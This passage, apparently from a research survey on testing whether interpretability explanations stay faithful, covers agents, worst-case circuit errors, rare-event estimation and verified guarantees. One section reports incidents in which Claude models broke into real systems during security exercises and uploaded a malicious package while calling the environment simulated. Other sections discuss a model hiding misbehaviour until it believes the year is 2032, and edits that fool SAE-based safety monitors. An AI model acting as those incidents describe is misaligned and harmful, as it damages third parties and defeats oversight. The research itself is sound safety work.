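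The target distribution therefore depends on the network itself. It changes whenever developers retrain the network, and nobody can sample it in advance from text that people or other models wrote. Developers can sample it by running the agent, but if the agent's actions could do damage, they have to replace the real tools with simulated ones, which changes $q$.

A faithfulness test alters the network, so it also changes $\pi$. Suppose researchers replay the original agent's transcripts and find that the altered network would choose a different action at 1% of steps, which is an average of only 0.65 steps in a 65-step transcript. If the altered network acts for itself, and the 1% applies independently at each step, it makes the same choices as the original at all 65 steps only 52% of the time ($0.99^{65}$). On average, between 17 and 18 of the 65 steps come at or after its first different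 choice. After that choice, it may be working from a history that the original agent would never have produced, and the researchers haven't measured its errors on such histories.

Many of these departures would be harmless, such as reading two files in a different order, and agents often recover from a mistake once they see an error message. The calculation is about how soon the inputs change, not how often the task fails. Replaying transcripts is still useful because both networks get exactly the same history at each step. But it can't show where small differences lead. That requires letting the altered network continue on its own.

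### What researchers have measured on agents

Gong and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a mechanism carries over to agents. They studied what determines whether Qwen3-8B calls a tool or replies in text, which is visible in the first token of its answer. They found pairs of coding prompts in which changing one verb, such as "write" to "discuss", switched the model from a tool call to a text reply. They averaged the difference in layer-24 activations over 300 such pairs to get a "tool-call vector". On 200 other pairs, adding the vector produced a tool call on every "discuss"-type prompt, and subtracting it prevented the call on every "write"-type prompt.

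They then used the same vector in runs from the telecom part of τ²-Bench, a test for agents, with contexts of 5,385–15,690 tokens and 16–43 available tools. Subtracting it prevented only 36.7% of tool calls. Adding it caused a call at 70.0% of the points where the model would otherwise have replied in text. A random vector of the same length changed 1.5% and 0.0% of these decisions, respectively, so the vector still affects the decision, but much less than on the short prompts.

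The logits are harder to interpret. Adding the vector raised the logit of the marker that opens a tool call by 7.39 on the short prompts and 19.42 in the agent runs, but it changed fewer decisions in the agent runs. A researcher with only the short-prompt results could not have predicted either agent-run result.

Gong and colleagues kept only short-prompt pairs in which the verb switched the decision, which may explain some of the drop from 100%. The agent runs also differed in topic, number of tools and history as well as length, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It measured only the model's next token after each intervention, not what the agent went on to do.

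Other studies use interpretability tools on agents without testing faithfulness in this way. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) trains probes on SAE features to predict, at each step, whether the agent needs a tool and how risky its next action is. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) runs an SAE over whole agent transcripts, but it takes the activations from a separate Gemma model and counts features only on the agent's outputs, leaving out the tools' responses. The features therefore describe the text as Gemma represents it, and the agent may represent it differently.

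There is therefore little direct evidence on agents. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much an SAE or a circuit changes an agent's predictions over tens of thousands of tokens of its own transcript, or of whether the error is larger on tool outputs than on the agent's own text. Nobody seems to have let an altered network keep acting and recorded how soon, and how seriously, its behavior departs from the original's. Kramár and colleagues tested inputs to Gemini but did not examine whether a probe could flag the model's own output while the model was still generating it.

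Even without agents, *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) calls interpretability at 64,000–128,000 tokens an open challenge. In its preliminary test, a small Llama model with an 8,192-token window kept about 0.4% of its attention patterns active and still found facts planted in long texts as often as the ordinary version (0.919 against 0.918). This is mildly encouraging, because if retrieval over long distances needs so few connections, circuits for it may be small enough to study.

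### Tests that look real, and real systems that look like tests

Another problem with imitation tools is that the model may be unable to tell them from real ones. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026 by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, while describing the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning.

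Anthropic later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from that run in isolation and asked whether the output came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system, but during the run the original model had clearly described only about 1% that way. The two figures aren't fully comparable because the copies were answering a question and the original commented unprompted. However, the original also described 72% of the outputs as part of the simulation. A dataset of isolated tool outputs would have badly misrepresented how the model treated the same outputs in context.

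The model's own turns also weakened the effect of an instruction. In replays from points near harmful actions, a reminder to stay within the scope of the task stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing in the context. This fell to 55% when the model had taken one more turn after the reminder, and to 40% after three. If researchers tested an explanation of how the model obeys such reminders only on prompts that end with one, they would miss whatever weakens the effect over later turns.

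Anthropic also replayed the transcripts with newer models, but cautions that the replays don't reliably show how those models would behave, because they were continuing another model's actions. It therefore built simulated exercises in which each model acted from the start. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. On real systems they might have behaved better, or they might have wrongly concluded that those systems were simulated too, as Mythos 5 did.

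Even when a test differs from a real system in only a few details, it is hard to know which details matter. When Anthropic added genuine-looking certificates and similar evidence to the Mythos 5 transcript, the model said more often that the target might be real but attacked at about the same rate. When Anthropic added one line stating that the host was on the public internet, in every replay the model stopped trying to upload the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

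Anthropic's investigators also applied interpretability tools to the transcript, including a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into paragraphs of English. At 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning described the environment as simulated, the translation indicated that the environment was real. Anthropic regards this as only weak evidence that the model had unspoken doubts, since the tool can invent things. The investigators also had no independent record of what the model represented at those moments, so they could not check how often the tool was right on this transcript. Confidence in the tool's translations has to come from its performance on other inputs, which may not resemble a run of over 1,800 actions.

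## Average inputs, rare inputs and the worst input found

Even with inputs from the right distribution, such as real transcripts from a deployed agent, researchers still have to decide how to summarise an explanation's errors. Most of the scores described so far are averages, and an average can hide a rare failure. If $e(x)$ is the error on input $x$, four possible summaries are:

- the mean, $\mathbb{E}[e(x)]$;
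- a percentile, such as the 99th, which is the smallest $t$ for which at least 99% of inputs have $e(x)\le t$;
- the largest error in a sample, $\max(e(x_1),\dots,e(x_n))$;
- the largest possible error, over every input that the distribution can produce.

Suppose the error is 10 on one input in 100,000 and 0.1 on all the others. The mean is about 0.1001, the 99th percentile is 0.1, and the largest possible error is 10. In a sample of 1,000 inputs, there is a 99% chance that the largest error will be 0.1. In a sample of a million, it will almost certainly be 10. The sample maximum therefore depends on how many inputs the researchers draw, and it can be lower than the largest possible error but never higher.

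Testing every input is rarely feasible, even for a task as narrow as IOI. With 15 templates and 100 names, there are more than 140 billion ways to pair an IOI sentence with an ABC sentence from the same template, even without varying the places and objects.

### The worst pairs in a million

Miller and colleagues had found that faithfulness varied widely between individual prompts, but uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ran the first systematic test of circuits on their worst inputs in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*. They tested published circuits for three tasks: IOI, Python documentation strings, and "greater-than", in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. For each task they drew 1,000 clean prompts and 1,000 corrupted ones and ran the circuit on all one million pairs, using resample ablation. They scored each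 pair by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's output and the circuit's.

The "mixed" rows of the table give these results. The "matched" rows come from a second test, in which the corrupted prompt resembled the clean one more closely.

| Circuit | Pairs | Mean | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile | Largest found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | mixed | 5.15 | 9.25 | 10.81 | 14.64 |
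| Documentation strings | mixed | 3.91 | 8.03 | 9.46 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | mixed | 2.09 | 4.23 | 4.63 | 5.31 |
| IOI | matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 3.85 | 8.83 |
| Documentation strings | matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 6.06 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

A divergence of 5.15 means that the tokens the model makes likely are, on (geometric) average, about 170 times less probable in the circuit's output than in the model's. The factor is only 1.8 at a divergence of 0.59 and nearly 7,000 at 8.83.

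Many of the worst IOI sentences involved a kiss or a necklace, as in "Then, Erica and Justin went to the house. Justin gave a kiss to". The researchers suspect that some components outside the circuit do nothing in most sentences but become active in romantic ones. When they grouped the million results by object, the circuit did especially badly on kisses and necklaces, but also on some other objects. The ten worst mixed pairs contain six different clean sentences, three of them about a basketball.

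The corrupted prompt can also make a pair bad. Seven of the ten worst pairs for documentation strings share one corrupted prompt, which has a parameter called "file". The circuit often predicted "file" even though the clean prompt didn't contain it. In the worst IOI pairs, the circuit often answered "them", a natural continuation of a corrupted prompt such as "Samuel and Adam went to the garden. Daniel gave a drink to". Taking the maximum over pairs searches the evaluation and replacement distributions together, so the worst pair doesn't have to contain an unusual clean prompt.

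The greater-than circuit was more robust, giving the same top answer as the model on all ten of its worst mixed pairs. Those pairs also have a simple explanation, since they combine a clean year such as 1694, after which only five endings are valid, with a corrupted year ending in 01, after which nearly all are valid.

The mixed figures need some caution because they are hard to reconcile with the outputs listed beside them. In one of the ten worst IOI pairs, with a divergence of 13.35, both the model and the circuit rank "Erica" first by a clear margin. A divergence that large would require the circuit to spread almost all its probability over many thousands of other tokens.

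### Whether mixing the prompts is fair

Mixing unrelated prompts makes the test harsher than the one researchers used to find these circuits. In the original IOI data, the corrupted prompt had the same place and object as the clean one and differed only in the names. A mixed pair can also differ in the object, so that information about a drink replaces information about a kiss.

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso reply that the place and object play no role in the published explanation of IOI, so it shouldn't matter which object the replacement activations come from. The replaced information isn't needed for the task, and the corrupted prompts follow the same narrow template.

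They also ran the matched test, with a million pairs built in the original way. The mean error for IOI fell by a factor of nearly nine, but the largest error fell only from 14.64 to 8.83, more than 15 standard deviations above the new mean. Mixing can't have caused the failures in this test. In many of the worst matched pairs, the circuit confidently repeated the subject, answering "Jacob" where the model answered "Stephen".

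The greater-than circuit did very well on matched pairs, but on its worst pair it still differed slightly from the model. After "1520 to 15", the model ranked the endings 30, 25 and 40 highest, while the circuit ranked 21, 23 and 22 highest. All six are valid, so a score based on valid answers would not show that the circuit had lost the model's bias toward round numbers.

The reply is fair to Wang and colleagues' explanation, but GPT-2 small does seem to use the object. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* found evidence of this by examining another set of rare inputs, the IOI prompts that the model gets wrong.

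### Scores on the model's own mistakes

In that study, GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name above the correct one on 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts. Under mean ablation, the 26-head circuit matched the model's ranking on 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Three automatically discovered circuits reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of the errors.

Because the errors are rare, the 26-head circuit still agrees with the model on about 98.8% of all prompts. A rule that always picks the indirect object would agree on 99.1% and reproduce none of the errors. Average agreement across the task therefore can't distinguish a circuit that explains the model's choices from one that merely solves the task.

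The researchers then searched for omitted parts that would bring the errors back, and restored 63 pairs of an attention head and a position. On 26,000 new prompts, including 225 errors, the share of errors reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on the other prompts fell by 0.41 percentage points. Random additions with the same structure never reproduced more than 41.3% of the errors.

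The extended circuit reproduced 137 errors that the original had missed. When the researchers replaced what the added heads read from the object word with what they would have read from "snack", the circuit returned to the right name on 107 of these prompts. So the object influences which name the network outputs in some sentences, mostly through the S-inhibition heads. Mixed pairs remove information that the network uses but the published explanation treats as irrelevant, so the harsher test exposes a real gap in the explanation.

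Circuits can miss errors for reasons other than rarity. Gemma 2 2B got 38.4% of the science questions in one fitting set wrong, yet a circuit with 1% of the edges preserved 80.3% of the model's right answers and only 54.4% of its wrong ones. Part of the gap arises because wrong answers tend to win by small margins, so a small disturbance can flip them. Several gaps on science questions shrank when the researchers compared wrong answers with right ones that had similar margins, but the gaps on IOI remained.

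A terrible score on a single prompt can also come from dividing by a model effect close to zero, as with the outliers that Miller and colleagues found. On one subject–verb agreement prompt, a circuit's distance from a perfect score rose from 0.267 with 31 edges to around 80 when Wu and colleagues added more edges. Without the division, the error tended to be larger on prompts where the model's effect was larger. The Kullback–Leibler divergence doesn't divide by the model's effect, so this criticism doesn't apply to the results for kisses and necklaces.

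### What a sample can bound

Researchers can bound a percentile with surprisingly few inputs. To get an upper bound on the 99th percentile, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso take a slightly higher percentile of the sample, and with a margin of 0.005 they need 1,049 independent samples for 95% confidence. In general, if $\hat x_p$ is the value at position $\lceil(p+\varepsilon)n\rceil$ when the $n$ errors are in ascending order, the probability that it is at least the true percentile $x_p$ is

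$$\Pr(\hat x_p\ge x_p)=F\big(\lceil(p+\varepsilon)n\rceil-1;\;n,\,p\big),$$

where $F$ is the cumulative binomial distribution. With 1,049 samples, the bound is the sixth-largest error. It is too low only if five or fewer of the samples come from the worst 1% of inputs, when the average number would be about 10.5.

This works whatever the errors look like, but it requires independent samples. The million mixed pairs aren't independent, because each prompt appears in 1,000 of them. The researchers suggest treating them as 1,000 independent samples, which gives 93% confidence for the same margin.

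The bound does not limit the error on the worst 1% of inputs. The largest error in a random sample can bound the error on more than 99% of inputs, if the sample is large enough. If a fraction $q$ of inputs have errors above some level, the chance that $n$ independent samples include none of them is $(1-q)^n\approx e^{-qn}$, which is 5% when $qn\approx3$. So with 95% confidence, no more than about $3/n$ of inputs have a larger error than the largest one in the sample. After a million independent samples, up to about three inputs in a million could still have arbitrarily large errors.

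The same calculation limits what a safety test with no failures can establish. If a system fails in none of 10,000 independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. At 100 million uses a day, that still allows 30,000 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would require about 300 million trials without a failure, all drawn from the same distribution as real use.

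### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Low-probability estimation is an attempt to get past this limit. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, posed the problem for language models at the Alignment Research Center. The inputs to the problem are a model $M$, a precisely defined distribution $D$, and a precisely defined event $C$, and the task is to estimate

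$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[C(M(x))=1]$$

when this probability is too small for random sampling to find a single case. In principle, the event could be that a circuit's output differs from the model's by more than some limit. The work described here instead estimates how often the model itself produces some output.

Such tiny probabilities matter partly because a deployed model may process a very large number of inputs, and partly because the input distribution may change. If some inputs are up to a million times as likely in deployment as in testing, the density-ratio bound is useful only when the probability in testing is far below one in a million.

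Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating the probability that a transformer gives a particular token the highest logit. The transformers had one, two or four layers, and the inputs were strings of 21 to 34 independently chosen tokens, such as random pieces of Python code. Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to get the true probabilities and selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use the equivalent of only 65,536 runs.

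Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, on which the event is more common, and weights each hit (an input that triggers the event) by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the new one. If 10% of the new inputs are hits, and each hit is a millionth as likely under the original distribution, the estimate is one in ten million. One of Wu and Hilton's versions makes each token more likely if it tends to raise the target's logit. Another takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can also find combinations of tokens that jointly raise the logit.

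The other approach, activation extrapolation, does not require finding an input that causes the event. Its best version, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each final-layer activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and a sorting trick avoids checking them one by one. Suppose the target token wins only when both parts are extreme, and each is extreme on one input in 10,000, independently of the other. The sample will contain six or seven activations where the first part is extreme and six or seven where the second is, but almost certainly none where both are. Combining the parts gives about 43 artificial activations where both are extreme, out of 4.3 billion, which matches the true probability of one in 100 million. If the two parts are uncorrelated but still depend on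 each other, the estimate can be badly wrong.

Both importance sampling methods beat activation extrapolation in this experiment, and all three beat random sampling. The token-by-token method did better than the random walk method on smaller models but worse on larger ones.

### The case for looking inside the network

Hilton nevertheless expects methods that use a network's internals to be necessary. The talk *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it believes that the year is 2032. Importance sampling has to find an input that convinces the model, but forged newspaper articles may contain a mistake, such as the wrong president. Researchers could randomise the details they can't predict, so that at least a few of the articles are convincing. Suppose that three neurons each activate when one such detail is correct, and that the model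 misbehaves when all three are active. A method that examines the internals might detect the danger without finding an input that activates all three.

The cryptographic hash function SHA-256 is an extreme case. Nobody can feasibly find an input that hashes to a given value, so importance sampling would fail, but treating the function's output as random immediately gives a good estimate of the probability that a random input produces that value.

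Such an estimate still depends on the choice of distribution. If none of the randomised articles could make the model behave as it would in 2032, the correct estimate is zero, however dangerous that behaviour would be. Someone asked Hilton why a probability on an ordinary distribution should be informative about an adversarial one. Hilton answered that adversarial training also requires people to think of plausible situations, but wasn't sure that this was a very good answer.

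### Results since 2024

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) returned to the same small models and inputs and found that Wu and Hilton's evaluation had favoured importance sampling. For the rarest events, importance sampling often found no hits and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had corrected such estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

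Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more likely ones. It starts with ordinary activations and keeps those that come closest to producing the target token. It then copies them and changes the copies at random, without letting them fall below the current threshold, before raising the threshold and repeating. If 10% of the activations pass each of eight thresholds, the estimated probability is $0.1^8$, or one in 100 million.

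These estimates were closer to the truth on average but varied more from token to token than those of quadratic logit decomposition, which were usually too high. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the new method did better on the one- and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, quadratic logit decomposition did better because its errors were mostly overestimates. Both methods can count activations that no input produces, a problem that also affects patching. Parulekar and Liu describe their method as "not a formal safety-certification method".

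*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) also estimates rare events in full-sized chat models, but the randomness comes from sampling replies to a fixed prompt rather than from sampling inputs. The study used 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them when it always chose its most probable next token, but 74.0% got at least one harmful reply when 10,000 replies were sampled for each request.

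An automated judge classified the 10,000 replies to each request. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would flag at least one harmless reply for 63% of the requests. But with Olmo 3 7B it flagged a reply for only 17.9% of requests, so its mistakes probably don't explain most of the result for Llama.

Angell and colleagues avoided taking 10,000 samples per request by using importance sampling with an altered copy of the model. They changed the copy's activations along the refusal direction to make harmful replies more common, then weighted each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. The resulting estimates matched the brute-force ones with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that harmless-looking rewordings of a request could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate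 estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to the probability for another.

The Alignment Research Center has gone back to simpler networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output without running any inputs through it. They start with the means, correlations and higher-order statistics (called cumulants) of the inputs, and calculate approximately how each layer changes them. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, this method beat random sampling across a wide range of compute, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger for rarer events.

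Hilton's talk connects this work to the matching sampling principle, the conjecture that if random sampling can estimate some quantity, a method that reasons from the network's structure should be able to do so at least as well, provided it is given the relevant structure. An explanation would then be good to the extent that it helps to calculate such quantities, whether or not a person could understand it. So far the results are for networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Hilton expects trained networks to be much harder, because the method would have to find and use all the structure that training created.

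## Guarantees over whole regions of inputs

Random sampling can put an upper bound on how common bad inputs are, which helps when inputs arrive at random. It gives no protection against an attacker who searches for bad inputs, because the attacker needs only one and can send it repeatedly. The target distribution can then put all its weight on that input. In that case, the density ratio is one divided by the input's probability under the evaluation distribution, and this ratio is usually so large that the bound on the target error is useless.

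Probabilities therefore stop mattering, and the question is about the set $Z$ of inputs that the attacker can produce. The explanation holds up if its error stays within some tolerance on all of them:

$$e(x)\le\delta\quad\text{for every }x\in Z.$$

A claim that an explanation is faithful on every input in a region is false if there is a single exception, however unlikely that input is in ordinary use. Testing a sample of inputs can refute such a claim but can't prove it, and *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) says that people commonly but invalidly infer that a model is robust because an attack on it failed. Testing every input is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 allows roughly $10^{94}$ prompts of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) concludes that practical verification needs a set of inputs with a compact description, so that one argument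 can cover many inputs.

### Circuits certified over a region of images

Neural network verifiers are programs that try to prove such claims. A verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs. It calculates the range of values each neuron can take over the region, working layer by layer from the input to the output. For example, if the input to a ReLU (a unit that turns negative numbers into zero) lies between −1 and 2, its output lies between 0 and 2. The calculated ranges are often wider than the true ones, so a verifier may fail to prove a true claim, but anything it proves holds for every input in the region.

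Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a verifier to find circuits in image classifiers. Write $f_G(z)$ for the network's output on $z$, and $f_C(z\mid\bar C=\alpha)$ for the output when the activations outside the circuit $C$ are fixed at $\alpha$. A circuit is input-robust if

$$\|f_C(z\mid\bar C=\alpha)-f_G(z)\|\le\delta\quad\text{for every }z\in Z,$$

where $Z$ contains every image within a small distance of some given images. Here the replacement activations stay fixed and the evaluation input varies. Patching robustness reverses this. For each given image $x_j$, it requires

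$$\|f_C(x_j\mid\bar C=\alpha)-f_G(x_j)\|\le\delta\quad\text{for every }\alpha\in\mathcal H_{\bar C}(Z),$$

where $\mathcal H_{\bar C}(Z)$ is the set of activations that the rest of the network produces on images in $Z$. This amounts to resample ablation with every replacement that the region can supply. (The guarantee in Certified Circuits concerns edits to the fitting data instead.)

A verifier normally checks one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues combine the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network, in which both receive the same input. The verifier then tries to bound the difference between their outputs. Sharing the input allows a tighter bound. Suppose the network computes $2x$, the circuit computes $1.9x$, and $x$ lies between 0 and 10. Considered separately, the outputs range from 0 to 20 and from 0 to 19, which shows only that they differ by at most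 20. On a shared input the difference is $0.1x$, which is at most 1. To check patching robustness, they run the full network on one image and pass its activations from outside the circuit to the copy, which runs on another image.

The search starts from the whole network and removes one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the circuit still passes a test. The certified version uses the verifier to test the whole region, while the ordinary versions test sampled inputs or use a single zero or mean replacement. The table gives the percentage of the ordinary versions' circuits that proved robust over the whole region.

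| Images | Input-robust (sampled inputs) | Patching-robust (zero ablation) | Patching-robust (mean ablation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.5 | 46.4 | 33.3 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2 | 58.0 | 55.7 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6 | 38.0 | 40.5 |
| TaxiNet (views from a taxiing aircraft) | 9.5 | 57.1 | 63.3 |

The certified circuits always scored 100% because the search rejected any removal that the verifier could not certify, so their size is more informative than their score. On CIFAR-10, the input-robust circuits had 19.2 filters on average, compared with 16.5 for the sampled ones, and the patching-robust circuits were about as large as the ordinary ones. Small robust circuits evidently exist, and the usual search misses them because it never tests for robustness. The certified search took between three minutes and an hour and a half per circuit on average,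 while the ordinary searches took less than a second.

A search that removes one part of a circuit at a time can stop before the circuit is minimal. In a network that computes $\text{ReLU}(x)-\text{ReLU}(x)+x$, for example, removing either ReLU alone changes the output, but removing both does not. Hadad and colleagues also prove that this can't happen if the circuit has to be robust to both inputs and patches, the patching region includes the input region, and any combination of reachable activations is itself reachable. Grant and colleagues' work on patching suggests that real networks rarely meet the last condition.

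### Synonyms and the features of replacement networks

Each pixel in an image can change by a tiny amount, which gives a natural region around the image. Text has no such region because tokens are discrete, so researchers have to decide which edits count as small.

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) searched for one-token edits that would change an SAE's features, using an adapted version of an existing method for finding adversarial prompts. They tested it on Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models. Some edits were meant only to change the active features as much as possible, some to imitate the features of an unrelated text, and others to switch a chosen feature on or off. In most of these settings, the edits manipulated the features effectively without notably affecting the language model's own activations. They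 conclude that SAEs may be unsuitable for monitoring without further processing.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried edits that should preserve meaning. They picked a target word with many dictionary senses in each of a set of Wikipedia sentences and reworded the text before it in three ways. The mildest edit replaced one word with a synonym from WordNet, a lexical database. The next replaced every content word before the target, and the strongest had a language model rephrase the sentence. They used the Jaccard index to compare the 20 most active features at the target word before and after each edit. The table gives the results for the worst layer of each model.

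| Model | Replacement network | One synonym | All synonyms | Full paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SAE | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | SAE | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SAE | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
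| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | SAE | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

An index of 0.27 means about 8 or 9 of the 20 features remain, and 0.05 means about 2 do. The SAE did slightly better on average across GPT-2's layers, with an index of 0.37 for one synonym and 0.13 for a full paraphrase.

These figures probably exaggerate the effect of rewording, because they compare the original sentence with a worst-case activation rather than with an actual reworded sentence. Ladner and Althoff ran the reworded sentences, recorded the activations at the target word, and drew a box around them with one side for each coordinate. They then searched the box for the activation that changed the features most. If two sentences give the activations $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, the box also contains $(0,1)$, which may not correspond to any sentence. With GPT-2's 768 coordinates, almost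 all of the box consists of points like $(0,1)$.

The same applies to the paper's opening example, a request about culturing a sample in a laboratory. Four of the eight most active features of a Gemma 2 2B SAE had biology-related labels, and all four dropped out of the top eight in the attacked version. A safety monitor that relied on those features would have missed the request. But the search found this result at a point in the box, and the paper doesn't give a sentence that produces it.

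### Bounding the gap between a layer and its replacement

A box that includes too much is less of a problem for a proof. If a claim holds for every point in the box, it also holds for the sentences that Ladner and Althoff used to build it. They call a replacement network $\delta$-equivalent to the model at layer $k$ if, for every activation $h$ in the box $\mathcal H_k$,

$$\|h-\text{SAE}_k(h)\|_\infty\le\delta\quad\text{or}\quad\|\text{MLP}_k(h)-\text{TC}_k(h)\|_\infty\le\delta,$$

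depending on whether the replacement is an SAE or a transcoder (TC). The norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest difference in any one coordinate. As with the stacked circuits, they build a network that computes the difference and ask a verifier to bound it.

Let $\delta^*$ be the smallest $\delta$ for which this is true. Finding it exactly is usually infeasible, but they can bound it from both sides. An attack searches the box for a large difference, and the largest it finds is a lower bound. The verifier then tries to prove that the difference never exceeds a given value. They lower the value if the proof succeeds and raise it if the proof fails, and the smallest value proved is an upper bound. For the SAE at layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B, the median bounds were 0.055 and 0.225 with one synonym, and 0.187 and 1.935 with full paraphrases. The gap is wider for paraphrases partly because the box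 is so large that, for most of the SAE's 131,072 features, the verifier can't determine whether the feature is on or off.

In GPT-2, the verified upper bound for the SAE at layer 1 was below 1, about as large as the changes that adversarial inputs caused in the model's own residual stream. The bound was much larger at later layers. The lower bound rose too, so the increase was not only due to the verifier becoming less precise.

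Ladner and Althoff then retrained the GPT-2 SAE for layer 6 with a penalty on the size of the error over the whole box. This lowered the verified bound by about 90%, but the median bound was still about 50, and for a quarter of the sentences it was above 870. (Activations tend to be larger in later layers, so a direct comparison with layer 1 isn't quite fair.) In a separate test with boxes of fixed size, retraining cut the median bound from 320 to 95 when each coordinate could move by 0.1. Nearer the original sentences, where each coordinate could move by only 0.01, it raised the median bound from 11 to 30, so a researcher who cares mainly about ordinary text might prefer the original SAE.

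The verifier can also prove that a feature stays in the top 20. It calculates the lowest value the feature can take in the box and checks that fewer than 20 other features could reach that value. Only 2 or 3 of the 20 features passed this test, and retraining improved the result only a little. The other 17 or 18 may still stay in the top 20 under every rewording, but the verifier couldn't prove it.

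These guarantees apply to one layer at a time. A guarantee for the whole model would have to track the reworded inputs through every attention head and MLP, and the calculated ranges usually become too wide to be informative. Ladner and Althoff propose checking each block separately, then checking that everything one block can output fits inside the region verified for the next. Their verified regions are still too small for this, by a factor of about five at layer 6 of GPT-2. The region also covers only the rewordings they generated of the text before one target word. It doesn't cover changes other than paraphrases, such as an attacker adding a sentence or switching language. As with SAEs on chat, a small error doesn't rule out a missing feature.

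### Fragile features or a fragile model

GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction on 21% of the one-synonym paraphrases. If the model treats two sentences differently, a faithful explanation should change too, so low feature overlap doesn't necessarily mean the replacement network is unfaithful. High overlap doesn't prove faithfulness either. Ladner and Althoff give the example of an SAE that shows the same harmless features on every input, which would have perfect overlap but explain nothing.

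The changed predictions alone don't seem to explain the low overlap. If the features changed completely on those 21% of paraphrases and stayed the same on the rest, the average overlap would be 0.79, far above GPT-2's 0.37. But the 21% was measured on paraphrases, while the overlap was measured at the worst activation in the box. A model can also process a paraphrase quite differently from the original and still make the same top prediction.

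Ladner and Althoff lean towards the model as the cause, because retraining brought the SAE much closer to the model but hardly increased the number of features that provably survive. That is reasonable, but the measure may also be partly responsible. The retrained SAE had only about 14 active features per sentence, so a list of its top 20 usually includes some inactive ones, which can change places without affecting the explanation. Even among active features, a tiny change can swap the 20th with the 21st.

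The results from Li and colleagues are better evidence against the SAEs. An SAE's only input is the model's activation, so if the activation hardly changes but the features change a lot, the instability must come from the SAE or from how researchers compare the features. Li and colleagues found no notable effect on the activations. This also weakens the objection that changing a single token can reverse a sentence's meaning, as adding "not" does, because an edit that changed the meaning for the model should have changed its activations too.

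So both the SAEs and the models seem to be fragile. To find out how much each contributes in a given case, a researcher could use real reworded sentences and measure how much the model's output, its activations and the features change for each one. A case counts against the replacement network only if the features change much and the output and activations do not.

### Compact proofs of accuracy

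Verifiers like these use a network's weights but don't require an understanding of how it works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether such an understanding makes it easier to prove things about a network. They trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next one down, and copies what it attends to.

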